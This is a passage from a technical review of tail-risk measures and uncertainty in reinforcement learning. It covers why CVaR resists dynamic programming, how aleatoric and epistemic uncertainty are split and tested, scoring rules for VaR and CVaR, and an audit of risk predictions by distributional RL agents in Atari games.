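| VaR or CVaR | Fails | Fails |

The proof first shows that dynamic programming requires the measure to have two properties. Doubling a random return must double its risk value, and the value of a sum of independent returns must be the sum of their values. CVaR has the first property but not the second. For example, if two stretches have independent mean delays, each spread evenly between 0 and 1 minute, then CVaR at κ = 0.5 is 0.75 for each but 1.33 for their total, not 1.5. An earlier result in statistics shows that every monotone measure with the additive property is a mixture of entropic risk measures, which average an exponential of the outcome. The doubling property rules out all mixtures except those of the mean and the two extremes, and a last step shows that the measure must be exactly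 one of these three.

These results assume that the unknown transition probabilities in different states are independent and that the set of plausible models has no gaps. CVaR fails even under these favorable assumptions, which makes the negative result stronger. For measures that do work, the paper proves that some optimal policy depends only on the current state and that standard algorithms approach it at a steady rate. The theorem explains why robust MDPs remain so popular even though they plan for the worst case. Apart from the mean in the redrawn case, no less conservative measure of this kind works with the same algorithms.

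Optimizing CVaR across models is still possible but requires a different method. The paper suggests adding information to the state, using nested measures, or improving the policy directly by gradient descent. It does not specify what to add to the state, but cites the tail level used by Chow and colleagues as a precedent. In the icy pass example, adding the tail level can lead to the wrong policy even when there is only one model. Adding the loss so far solves the problem for pooled CVaR but does not carry over directly, because CVaR across models depends on each model's average loss, which a single trip does not reveal. Finding the best policy for VaR across fixed models is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on all such problems. The paper lists the difficulty for CVaR as unknown.

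### Seeking ignorance and avoiding noise

All the methods so far penalize epistemic uncertainty. Vlastelica and colleagues' planner instead rewards it while the agent is still learning, and penalizes aleatoric uncertainty. A pooled CVaR would give the same score to an unfamiliar road and a familiar but erratic one if their predicted losses had the same distribution. This planner favors the unfamiliar road because driving there improves the model much more than driving on the erratic one.

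The bonus makes sense only if later trips can use the knowledge. Suppose a fleet will make 1,000 trips and can use either the two-model road or a detour with a certain loss of 2. The road has a mean loss of 2.9, so for a single trip the detour is better even on average. If the fleet instead tests the road for 50 trips, it will almost certainly learn which model is true. Using the road afterwards only if it is safe gives an expected total loss of about 1,190, compared with 2,000 for always taking the detour.

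The test trips would cause 1.45 crashes on average, and about ten if the road is dangerous. That may be acceptable in a simulator or with a small robot that survives a fall, but not with passengers on board. In that case, the operator should get the same information from slow drives or an instrumented vehicle. Separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are essential here, because a bonus for total uncertainty would also reward the agent for seeking out noise.

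### Which approach fits which problem

With fixed data, the main danger is that the policy will exploit errors in the model, so the objective has to penalise epistemic uncertainty even if the user is indifferent to risk. 1R2R is a reasonable starting point if the environment is also noisy. If the noise is harmless, the criterion of Depeweg and colleagues with γ = 0 avoids sacrificing expected return to protect against it. The published settings for both methods came from trials in the real environment. An engineer who cannot run such trials should train policies at several settings and compare them on models not used in training.

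With **online learning**, whether the agent should seek or avoid epistemic uncertainty depends on how serious a failure would be. If failures are minor, seeking uncertainty saves time. If they are serious but the system has a safe, slow mode, RACER's gradual approach has the best experimental support among the methods here. For a small problem in which a few observations change the best plan, such as whether to turn back after a skid, Bayes-adaptive planning is worth the computation.

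In safety-critical control, the method that finds the policy should not also supply the evidence that it is safe. For the same trips, the stepwise figure was 13.0 minutes and the true figure was 4.97, and the recursion that selected the icy pass gave a CVaR that no plan could achieve. It is safer to generate a handful of candidate policies with any practical objective, then run each through the two-loop simulation and compare the CVaRs of the total loss. Candidates with equal CVaRs can be ranked by their mean losses. The simulation has to include the policy's reactions to what it observes. If the operator can state a set of plausible models but no credible weights for them, a robust MDP is the only option with both an exact planning method and a guarantee for every model in the set. That guarantee covers only the expected loss, so the operator still has to check the worst trips.

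## Testing the split and the tail against real outcomes

A simulation can compare policies, but all of its figures come from the learned models, so checking them requires outcomes that the models have not seen. Engineers can use such outcomes to check separately the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, the tail, and the decisions based on the tail, since a model can pass one of these checks and fail another.

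The split needs checking even when the model predicts single steps perfectly. On the 20 stretches with an unknown drift, a model that attributed all the uncertainty about each stretch to noise would predict single stretches as well as the correct model, but its CVaR for the trip would be 2.92 minutes instead of 4.97. A model that attributed all of it to the drift would give 13.0 minutes.

### Two estimates that rise and fall together

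If the aleatoric and epistemic estimates measure different things, some inputs should score high on one and low on the other. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested this on image classification in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They reimplemented nineteen methods, including deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, and compared them on CIFAR-10 and, with one exception, on the much larger ImageNet. Twelve produce several plausible predictions for each image, so the entropy split applies to them. For each of the twelve, they ranked the test images by average entropy (the aleatoric estimate) and by mutual information (the epistemic estimate), then compared the two rankings.

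The rankings were nearly the same. On ImageNet, the rank correlation (1 means an identical order) was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. A second way of splitting the uncertainty gave similar results.

Some correlation is legitimate, because ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones, so the networks also have less data about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They used the second split, so the figure is only a rough guide for the entropy version, but it is well below 0.78.

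They also tested each kind of uncertainty separately. For the epistemic kind, they mixed normal photographs with corrupted ones and checked whether the estimates were higher for the corrupted photographs. The best method, Mahalanobis, measures how far an image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation. But it had trained on corruptions of the same severity as those in the test, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity level.

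To test estimates of aleatoric uncertainty, Mucsányi and colleagues took the entropy of several people's labels for each photograph as its true ambiguity. Almost every method had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with this entropy. The exception was Mahalanobis, which had practically no correlation, as a purely epistemic estimate should. When they paired Mahalanobis with the uncertainty of an ordinary network, the two estimates had a correlation of only 0.15. Two specialised estimators may therefore work better than splitting the output of one.

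Part of the high correlation may come from the entropy formulas themselves. Suppose two networks disagree about the odds of a crash by the same factor, about 2.7, on two roads:

| | Crash probabilities | Average entropy | Mutual information | CVaRs at τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous road | 38% and 62% | 0.66 | 0.030 | 100 and 100 |
| Safer road | 0.6% and 1.6% | 0.06 | 0.0012 | 12 and 33 |

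Both entropy measures are much higher on the dangerous road, even though the networks disagree about the odds by the same amount on both roads. Mutual information is 25 times higher on the road where the two CVaRs agree than on the road where they differ, so an engineer who used it to find unreliable tail estimates would investigate the wrong road.

### Objections to entropy and mutual information

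*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) calls the entropy split arguably the most common entropy-based way to measure predictive uncertainty in machine learning. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue that the split's measures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty both have incoherent properties. They also question whether the two uncertainties should add up to a total, and report experiments on vision tasks that support their concerns.

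Before the first toss of the coin with an unknown bias, when every bias seems equally plausible, the total entropy is 0.69. The formula classes 0.50 of this as aleatoric and 0.19 as epistemic, so 72 per cent of the uncertainty counts as irreducible, although the coin might have two heads. But the aleatoric figure does shrink with more data, falling to 0.25 if the first ten tosses all come up heads and to 0.05 after 100 heads.

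Average entropy estimates the randomness using current beliefs, which can be wrong. Using average entropy as an estimate is reasonable, but telling an operator that more data could never reduce it is not.

Researchers have responded by listing properties that a good measure should have. In *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions*, Goring, Paoletti and colleagues (2026) propose measuring uncertainty by the size of the smallest region that contains most of the probability, for example 95 per cent, and prove that their measures satisfy a set of such properties. But the approach ignores unlikely outcomes by design. A cluster of crash losses with a total probability of 1 per cent can lie entirely outside the 95 per cent region, and the measure would then stay the same if every crash were ten times worse. The measure may suit someone who wants to predict the most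 likely outcome, but it is unsuitable for tail risk.

### A good fit with the wrong split

Networks with latent inputs have a more basic problem. They represent noise with a random input z and ignorance with a distribution over weights, but Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2019) showed in *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* that such a network can shift part of the explanation between the weights and z and fit the data equally well.

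In their simplest case, the prediction depends on W(x + z), where x is a measured input and W is a weight. Dividing W by a constant C and replacing each z with Cz − (1 − C)x leaves every past prediction unchanged:

(W/C) × (x + Cz − (1 − C)x) = W(x + z)

The prior can give wrong values a higher probability density than the true ones. Suppose z has a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and the average of x² is 4. With C = 0.8, the replacement values of z have an average square of 0.8 instead of 1. The prior density on z is higher for smaller values, so it is higher for the wrong values, and their advantage grows with every data point. The prior on W counts only once, so it cannot offset that growing advantage. Yacoby and colleagues proved that, with enough data, some wrong combination of weights and latent inputs almost certainly has a higher posterior probability than the true one.

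The network fits the old trips perfectly, so the error appears only on new trips, for which the network draws z from its original distribution. With C = 0.8, W is 25 per cent too large. The network therefore overestimates both the effect of x and the noise by 25 per cent, and its predicted tail is wrong.

The proof concerns only the single most probable combination. Yacoby and colleagues leave open whether averaging correctly over all values of z would avoid the problem, but they found the same fault in networks trained by standard variational inference. The latent inputs had encoded part of the training data instead of behaving like random noise. The networks reproduced the data well, but their split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty differed from the one Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) gave.

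Yacoby and colleagues' remedy starts with the weights of an ordinary network and sets every latent input to zero, so the weights have to fit the data first. It then penalises any dependence of z on x and any departure of z from its assumed distribution. Average predictions were better than those from standard variational inference on all eleven data sets, although some of the differences were small, and the split came closer to HMC's. The mutual information between z and x fell from 0.43 to 0.03 on one synthetic data set but rose slightly on another. They present the method as an extension of their theory, not as something ready for safety-critical use.

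The choice of inference method alone can change the split. When Depeweg and colleagues adjusted their divergence towards standard variational inference, the share of uncertainty assigned to z grew until the epistemic part vanished. An epistemic estimate near zero may therefore be a product of the algorithm. Fitting a small version of the problem with a second method, ideally HMC, is a good way to check.

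A less demanding check is to retrain the model on a random half of its data. If epistemic uncertainty shrinks at the usual 1/√n rate, its standard deviation should be about 40 per cent larger with half the data. The aleatoric part should stay roughly the same. If the epistemic part does not change, it isn't measuring a lack of data. If the aleatoric part changes a lot, some of it is probably epistemic.

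### Whether the distinction is well defined

Some researchers think the problem is the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, not the methods. Engineers have long debated this, for example in Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's *Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?* (*Structural Safety*, 2009). *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) credits the engineering reliability literature with the observation that the split depends on the chosen class of models. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes the boundary as a decision about where to stop refining, "not a property of the world".

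The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can still be useful even though it depends on the model. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a calibration method for classifiers, defines aleatoric uncertainty as the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the exact probability of each outcome given the inputs. That definition is clear enough to use when the list of inputs is fixed.

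*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) raises a harder objection, which holds even when the model is fixed. Suppose a bridge on the pass either can or cannot carry a lorry, and both seem equally likely. A million car trips would leave that belief at 50 per cent, but one inspection would settle the question. The uncertainty is not random, yet more of the usual data would not reduce it. Using a similar example, the paper proves that no definition of epistemic uncertainty can both equal the mutual information and be the part that vanishes with more training data. It concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on how one can collect data.

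According to Alamri and colleagues, Sale and colleagues (2026) defend the distinction as sound and blame its difficulties on the current mathematical frameworks. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers have used the two terms for several different quantities, and proposes starting instead from the decision and its loss. The gap between the pooled and average CVaR fits this approach because it is the expected saving from learning the true model before setting a reserve. An operator can use that figure without deciding what kind of uncertainty it represents.

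Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that the source of the uncertainty may not matter for a single decision that cannot wait. A pooled CVaR for one trip needs no split. Over many steps or trips, the engineer has to know which unknowns stay the same, such as the strength of the bridge, and which vary, such as the ice from day to day, because that determines whether errors add up or cancel. This distinction holds even if the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" do not have agreed meanings.

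The split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty misses errors that the model cannot represent. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* calls this ontological uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether the variables and the class of models are adequate. The decomposition by Alamri and colleagues has a separate bias term, which measures how far the average prediction lies from the true distribution. We can compute the aleatoric and epistemic terms from the model alone, but estimating the bias requires real outcomes because it depends on the true distribution.

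### Counting the losses beyond VaR

The simplest test of a predicted tail is to count how often the loss exceeds the predicted VaR. At τ = 0.05, this should happen on about 5 per cent of new trips. If the model is correct, 250 independent trips will produce 12.5 exceedances on average, and between 6 and 19 about 95 per cent of the time. A count of 30 would be strong evidence that the VaR is too low.

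A count within that range is weaker evidence, because if the true rate is 8 per cent, the expected count is 20 and the test would detect the error only about half the time. The count is also harder to interpret when a few outcomes have large probabilities. If 1 per cent of trips end in a crash and the rest have no loss, the correct VaR at τ = 0.05 is zero, and the loss exceeds it on only 1 per cent of trips. The engineer should then compare predicted and observed crash rates directly.

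The overall count can match the prediction even when the VaR is wrong for some groups of trips. Suppose 50 of 1,000 trips exceed their VaR, as predicted, but all 50 are among the 100 winter trips. The VaR is then too low in winter, when half the trips exceed it, and too high the rest of the year. The engineer should therefore count separately for each season, type of road and level of predicted risk. These checks cannot be extended to individual inputs. *CLEAR* cites a proof that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee the right coverage for every input from finite data unless its intervals are infinitely wide.

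Counting crashes is also a poor test of epistemic uncertainty if all the trips share one road. In the fleet example, which has two equally plausible models, a thousand trips would produce either about 10 crashes or about 100. Either result would seem to contradict the pooled forecast of 5.5 per cent, even though that forecast was reasonable for someone who did not know which model was true.

To test such a belief, the engineer needs many roads that were absent from the training data. Of 40 such roads, about half should have the lower crash rate. The test data should therefore consist of whole roads, seasons or vehicles that the training data left out. If trips were split at random, the training data would include some trips from every road, and the engineer would learn little about how the model performs on new roads.

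### Scoring VaR and CVaR together

Exceedance counts do not depend on how large the losses beyond VaR are, so they cannot test CVaR. Comparing the predicted CVaR with the average of the worst observed losses is awkward when each trip has its own prediction. Forecasters usually solve that problem by computing a score from each forecast and its outcome, then averaging the scores. A good score is lowest on average when the forecast is correct.

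No such score exists for CVaR alone. At τ = 0.5, a trip whose loss is always 3 and a trip whose loss is 6 a quarter of the time and zero otherwise both have a CVaR of 3. A valid score would therefore be lowest, on average, at a forecast of 3 for each of them. It would also be lowest at 3 for an equal mixture of the two, because the average score for the mixture is the average of the two scores. But the CVaR of the mixture is 3.75. The same effect makes the pooled CVaR differ from the average CVaR.

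Scoring a forecast of VaR and CVaR together avoids the difficulty. If v is the forecast of VaR, c is the forecast of CVaR, and c is positive, one valid score is

S = log c + (v + (L − v)+ / τ) / c

The expression in the large brackets comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev's minimisation formula. For any c, the average of this expression is lowest when v is the true VaR, and that lowest value is the true CVaR. The average score is then log c + CVaR/c, which is lowest when c equals the true CVaR. Lower scores are better, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true VaR and CVaR.

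On the twenty trips over the pass, with τ = 0.10, a forecast with a VaR of 10 and a CVaR of 60 scores 5.09. With the same VaR, a forecast with a CVaR of 30 scores 5.40, and one with a CVaR of 120 scores 5.29. An exceedance count would give all three forecasts the same result.

A single score means little, so the engineer should compare it with the score of a simple alternative, such as the VaR and CVaR of all past trips. The score also depends heavily on a few bad outcomes. If the test data contain no crash, a forecast that leaves crashes out will score better. Even 300 test trips without a crash are consistent with a crash rate of 1 per cent, by the same calculation as before.

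### Fitting the weight of each part

When a tail estimate fails these tests, the obvious correction is to widen it. Multiplying the whole spread by one factor works badly if only one of the two uncertainties has the wrong scale. *CLEAR* therefore fits a separate factor for each, using intervals of the form

prediction ± (γ₁ × aleatoric width + γ₂ × epistemic width)

Suppose the aleatoric width is 3 minutes on all roads, while the epistemic width is 0.1 minutes on familiar roads and 0.5 on unfamiliar ones. Tests show that the intervals should extend 6 minutes either side of the prediction on familiar roads and 10 minutes on unfamiliar ones. A single factor that gives the correct width on familiar roads gives only 6.8 minutes on unfamiliar ones. Multiplying the aleatoric width by γ₁ = 1.67 and the epistemic width by γ₂ = 10 gives the correct width on both. The ensemble's epistemic widths ranked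 the roads correctly but were much too small.

The method has four steps:

1. Train many models on resampled data. The median of their predictions is the final prediction, and their spread is the epistemic width.
2. Fit quantiles to the errors of that prediction, which gives the aleatoric width.
3. For each of several ratios γ₂/γ₁, find the smallest γ₁ for which the intervals contain the required share of a separate set of data.
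4. Keep the ratio with the lowest quantile loss, the penalty described earlier for training a network to predict quantiles.

On 17 real data sets, the intervals kept the intended coverage and were, on average, 28.3 and 17.5 per cent narrower than those from two calibrated baselines that each used only one of the uncertainties. The researchers report similar gains with deep ensembles. The epistemic term shrinks to zero as training data accumulate, but with limited data it keeps intervals from being too narrow where data are sparse. *JUCAL* also calibrates the two uncertainties jointly, but for classification.

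*CLEAR* calibrates two-sided intervals, not CVaR. A 95 per cent interval can have perfect coverage while the losses beyond it are far worse than expected. *CLEAR* notes that another metric could replace the quantile loss in step 4, so an engineer might choose both factors with the joint score for VaR and CVaR. This seems a natural extension, but *CLEAR* did not test it on its 17 data sets. The fitted factors also reflect the conditions in the calibration data. If those data include no unfamiliar roads, they provide no evidence about how large γ₂ should be on such roads.

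### Whether the tail estimate improves decisions

A tail estimate can be well calibrated on average and still lead to bad decisions, because a policy uses it mainly in the few situations where the options seem to differ in risk. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026), a preprint from July, tests the estimates in those situations. Its agents play small versions of the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix. They use distributional reinforcement learning, which predicts a distribution of returns for each action.

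The audit looks for states where the predictions imply a trade-off between an action's average result and its risk. It compares the quantiles of the two actions with the best predicted means:

gap = average absolute difference between matching quantiles − absolute difference between the means

If one action has losses of 4, 5 and 6 and a second has losses of 1, 5 and 9, their means are equal and the gap is 2. If the second action's losses are instead 6, 7 and 8, it is worse at every quantile and the gap is zero. Every sensible risk measure then ranks the first action as better, so risk makes no difference to the choice. Prasad calls a positive gap a claimed risk trade-off.

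Checking a claim requires knowing the true distributions. This is possible in a game because the experimenter can save its state and restart from it as often as needed. For each trained agent, Prasad collected 2,000 states, ranked them by the size of the gap and selected 49 from across the ranking. Prasad then ran 2,000 real games with each of the two actions from each selected state and compared the predicted gap with the actual one.

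The audit refutes a claim if the predicted gap is larger than the real games could plausibly produce. It confirms a claim if the real gap is larger than the gap that appears by chance between two halves of the games for a single action. Both tests correct for the large number of comparisons.

There were 33 trained agents, which used three well-known methods. QR-DQN predicts a fixed set of quantiles, C51 predicts probabilities on a fixed grid of returns, and IQN can predict any quantile on request. The table gives the share of claims that the audit refuted among the top 2 per cent of the ranking:

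| Method | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| C51 | 81% | 95% | 57% |
| IQN | 64% | 79% | 40% |

The audit confirmed none of the claims in these 33 runs, and the correlation between predicted and real gaps was close to zero. In one in five of QR-DQN's top Breakout states, the networks predicted different risks for the two actions even though the ball was already lost and all 2,000 games ended with the same return.

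Large claims are easier to refute than small ones, so a high refutation rate at the top of the ranking is not conclusive by itself. Prasad shuffled each QR-DQN agent's claims among its states and repeated the test. The shuffled claims were refuted 81 per cent of the time and the real ones 79 per cent, so the networks were no better than chance at assigning their largest predicted risks to the right states.

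A test that confirms nothing might be too weak, so Prasad checked the audit on a corridor of ten steps where the size of each risk was known. At every step, the agent chooses between a safe action and a gamble with the same average result, and the screen shows how much the gamble can win or lose. The audit confirmed 97 per cent of the claims, and the unconfirmed ones were all at steps where the gamble had no risk. In a version with much smaller gambles, it confirmed 96 to 100 per cent of the real risks. The correlation between predicted and real gaps was 0.92 in the first version and 0.89 in the second. QR-DQN can therefore learn risk correctly when the risk is simple and visible. Prasad acknowledges that the corridor does not show that the audit would detect every faint risk in a complicated game.

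### Good advice in one game and bad advice in another

False claims might do no harm if the agent still chose the safer action. For the QR-DQN agents, Prasad took the top-ranked states where the real CVaRs of the two actions clearly differed, and checked which action had the lower predicted CVaR. The alternative was to ignore risk and choose the action with the better predicted mean. At τ = 0.10, the results were:

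| Game | States | Safer action chosen by CVaR | Safer action chosen by mean | Excess CVaR, choosing by CVaR | Excess CVaR, choosing by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 27 | 81% | 44% | 0.20 | 1.36 |
| Seaquest | 35 | 34% | 63% | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Asterix | 27 | 52% | 48% | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The predicted CVaR was clearly useful in Breakout, but an agent that followed it in Seaquest would have done worse than by tossing a coin. The samples are small, and the Seaquest result is only just significant at this tail level, though the evidence is much stronger at τ = 0.25. Results also varied between methods. IQN's predictions were useful in Breakout, no better than chance in Seaquest and worse than ignoring risk in Asterix. C51's were worse than ignoring risk in all three games. Prasad found no way to tell in advance how useful an agent's predictions would be.

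The predicted CVaR helped in Breakout even though the audit confirmed no trade-offs between mean and risk there. One explanation is that an action can be worse both on average and in the tail, so the predicted CVaR may have picked out the better action where the predicted means got the order wrong.

Three attempted repairs helped little:

- **Training for CVaR.** When agents learned to choose actions by CVaR from the start, the audit still refuted 88 to 98 per cent of the top claims and confirmed none.
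- **Ensembles.** Averaging five networks reduced the refutation rate from 95 to 81 per cent in Breakout and from 95 to 57 per cent in Asterix, but it barely changed in Seaquest. The audit confirmed eight claims in Breakout and none elsewhere.
- **Recalibration.** Rescaling the gaps worked well in the corridor. In the games, the only rescaling that reduced refutations shrank the top claims to between 12 and 22 per cent of their size, and no real trade-off remained among the predictions.

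The ensemble test averaged the networks' quantiles, which leaves their disagreement out of the CVaR, as the earlier example of five networks showed. It therefore does not show whether a pooled CVaR, or a rule for trusting the networks less when they disagree, would have done better. There is some reason to think disagreement could help, because when Prasad trained several agents on the same game, the others typically reproduced only about 4 per cent of the size of any one agent's top claims.

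The recalibration result is more worrying for anyone who relies on calibration alone. A model that predicts no differences in risk passes the calibration test because it has no predicted differences that could be wrong, but it is useless to a planner.

### Two mistakes that produce a convincing audit

Prasad's first two attempts at the audit gave wrong answers, and both mistakes are easy to repeat in any simulator. In the first, copying the saved game also copied its random number generator, so every restart produced the same future. The real outcomes therefore seemed to have no randomness, and all predicted risk looked false. The code reported no error, and Prasad noticed only because a game with random events had become predictable. Giving every copy a new random seed fixes the problem.

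The second mistake was using too few games. Two samples from the same distribution differ by chance, so the measured gap between them is above zero even when the true gap is zero. With 200 games per action, this false gap averaged about 0.07 in one Breakout state and exceeded 0.22 in one case in twenty. With a fixed threshold of 0.05, noise alone was enough to confirm two thirds of the claims. Using ten times as many games reduces the false gap only about threefold, so the threshold has to be set by comparing samples known to come from the same distribution.

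### What the audit means for dynamics models

The audit tested networks that predict returns directly, and Prasad does not claim that the results carry over to dynamics models. Prasad attributes the false claims to these networks learning partly from their own predictions for later states while the policy is still changing. Rollouts from a dynamics model do not depend on that process, so the results might not apply to them, although they have the accumulated errors described earlier.

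The audit also compares predictions with the randomness of the game alone, so it would count a prediction as false if epistemic uncertainty had made it wide, even though a pooled CVaR is supposed to include that uncertainty. This is unlikely to explain the results, since the largest claims were no better placed than shuffled ones, but it matters to anyone who repeats the audit with an ensemble. They should judge the epistemic part on many unfamiliar environments, as with the unfamiliar roads.

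Prasad suggests the same procedure for robots, which is to find the states where the model predicts clearly different risks and run most of the real trials there. For the car, this would mean driving repeatedly through the few bends where the model predicts that one speed is much riskier than another. Physical trials can't restart from exactly the same state or be repeated 2,000 times, so they can detect only large differences. Where a crash is possible, they should also use a test track or a dummy load.

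### What a tail-risk report should state

Anyone who publishes a tail-risk figure for a learned model should state:

- the loss, the period or number of trips it covers, the tail levels τ and κ, and whether the figure is a plug-in, average, pooled, nested or worst-case CVaR
- which unknowns stay fixed during a trip or across a fleet, and which vary
- the prior or the plausibility level, and how much the figure changes under a reasonable alternative
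- how many models and rollouts produced the figure, how many of those rollouts lie in the tail, and what happened to rollouts that left the range of the data
- how many severe losses the training and test data contain, with an upper bound on their rate if there are none
- the expected and observed exceedances for each important group of trips, and the joint score for VaR and CVaR compared with a simple baseline, all on roads or conditions that were not used for training
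- how often the option with the lower predicted risk was really the safer one, compared with a choice that ignores risk
- which data would reduce the epistemic part, and whether anyone can collect them safely
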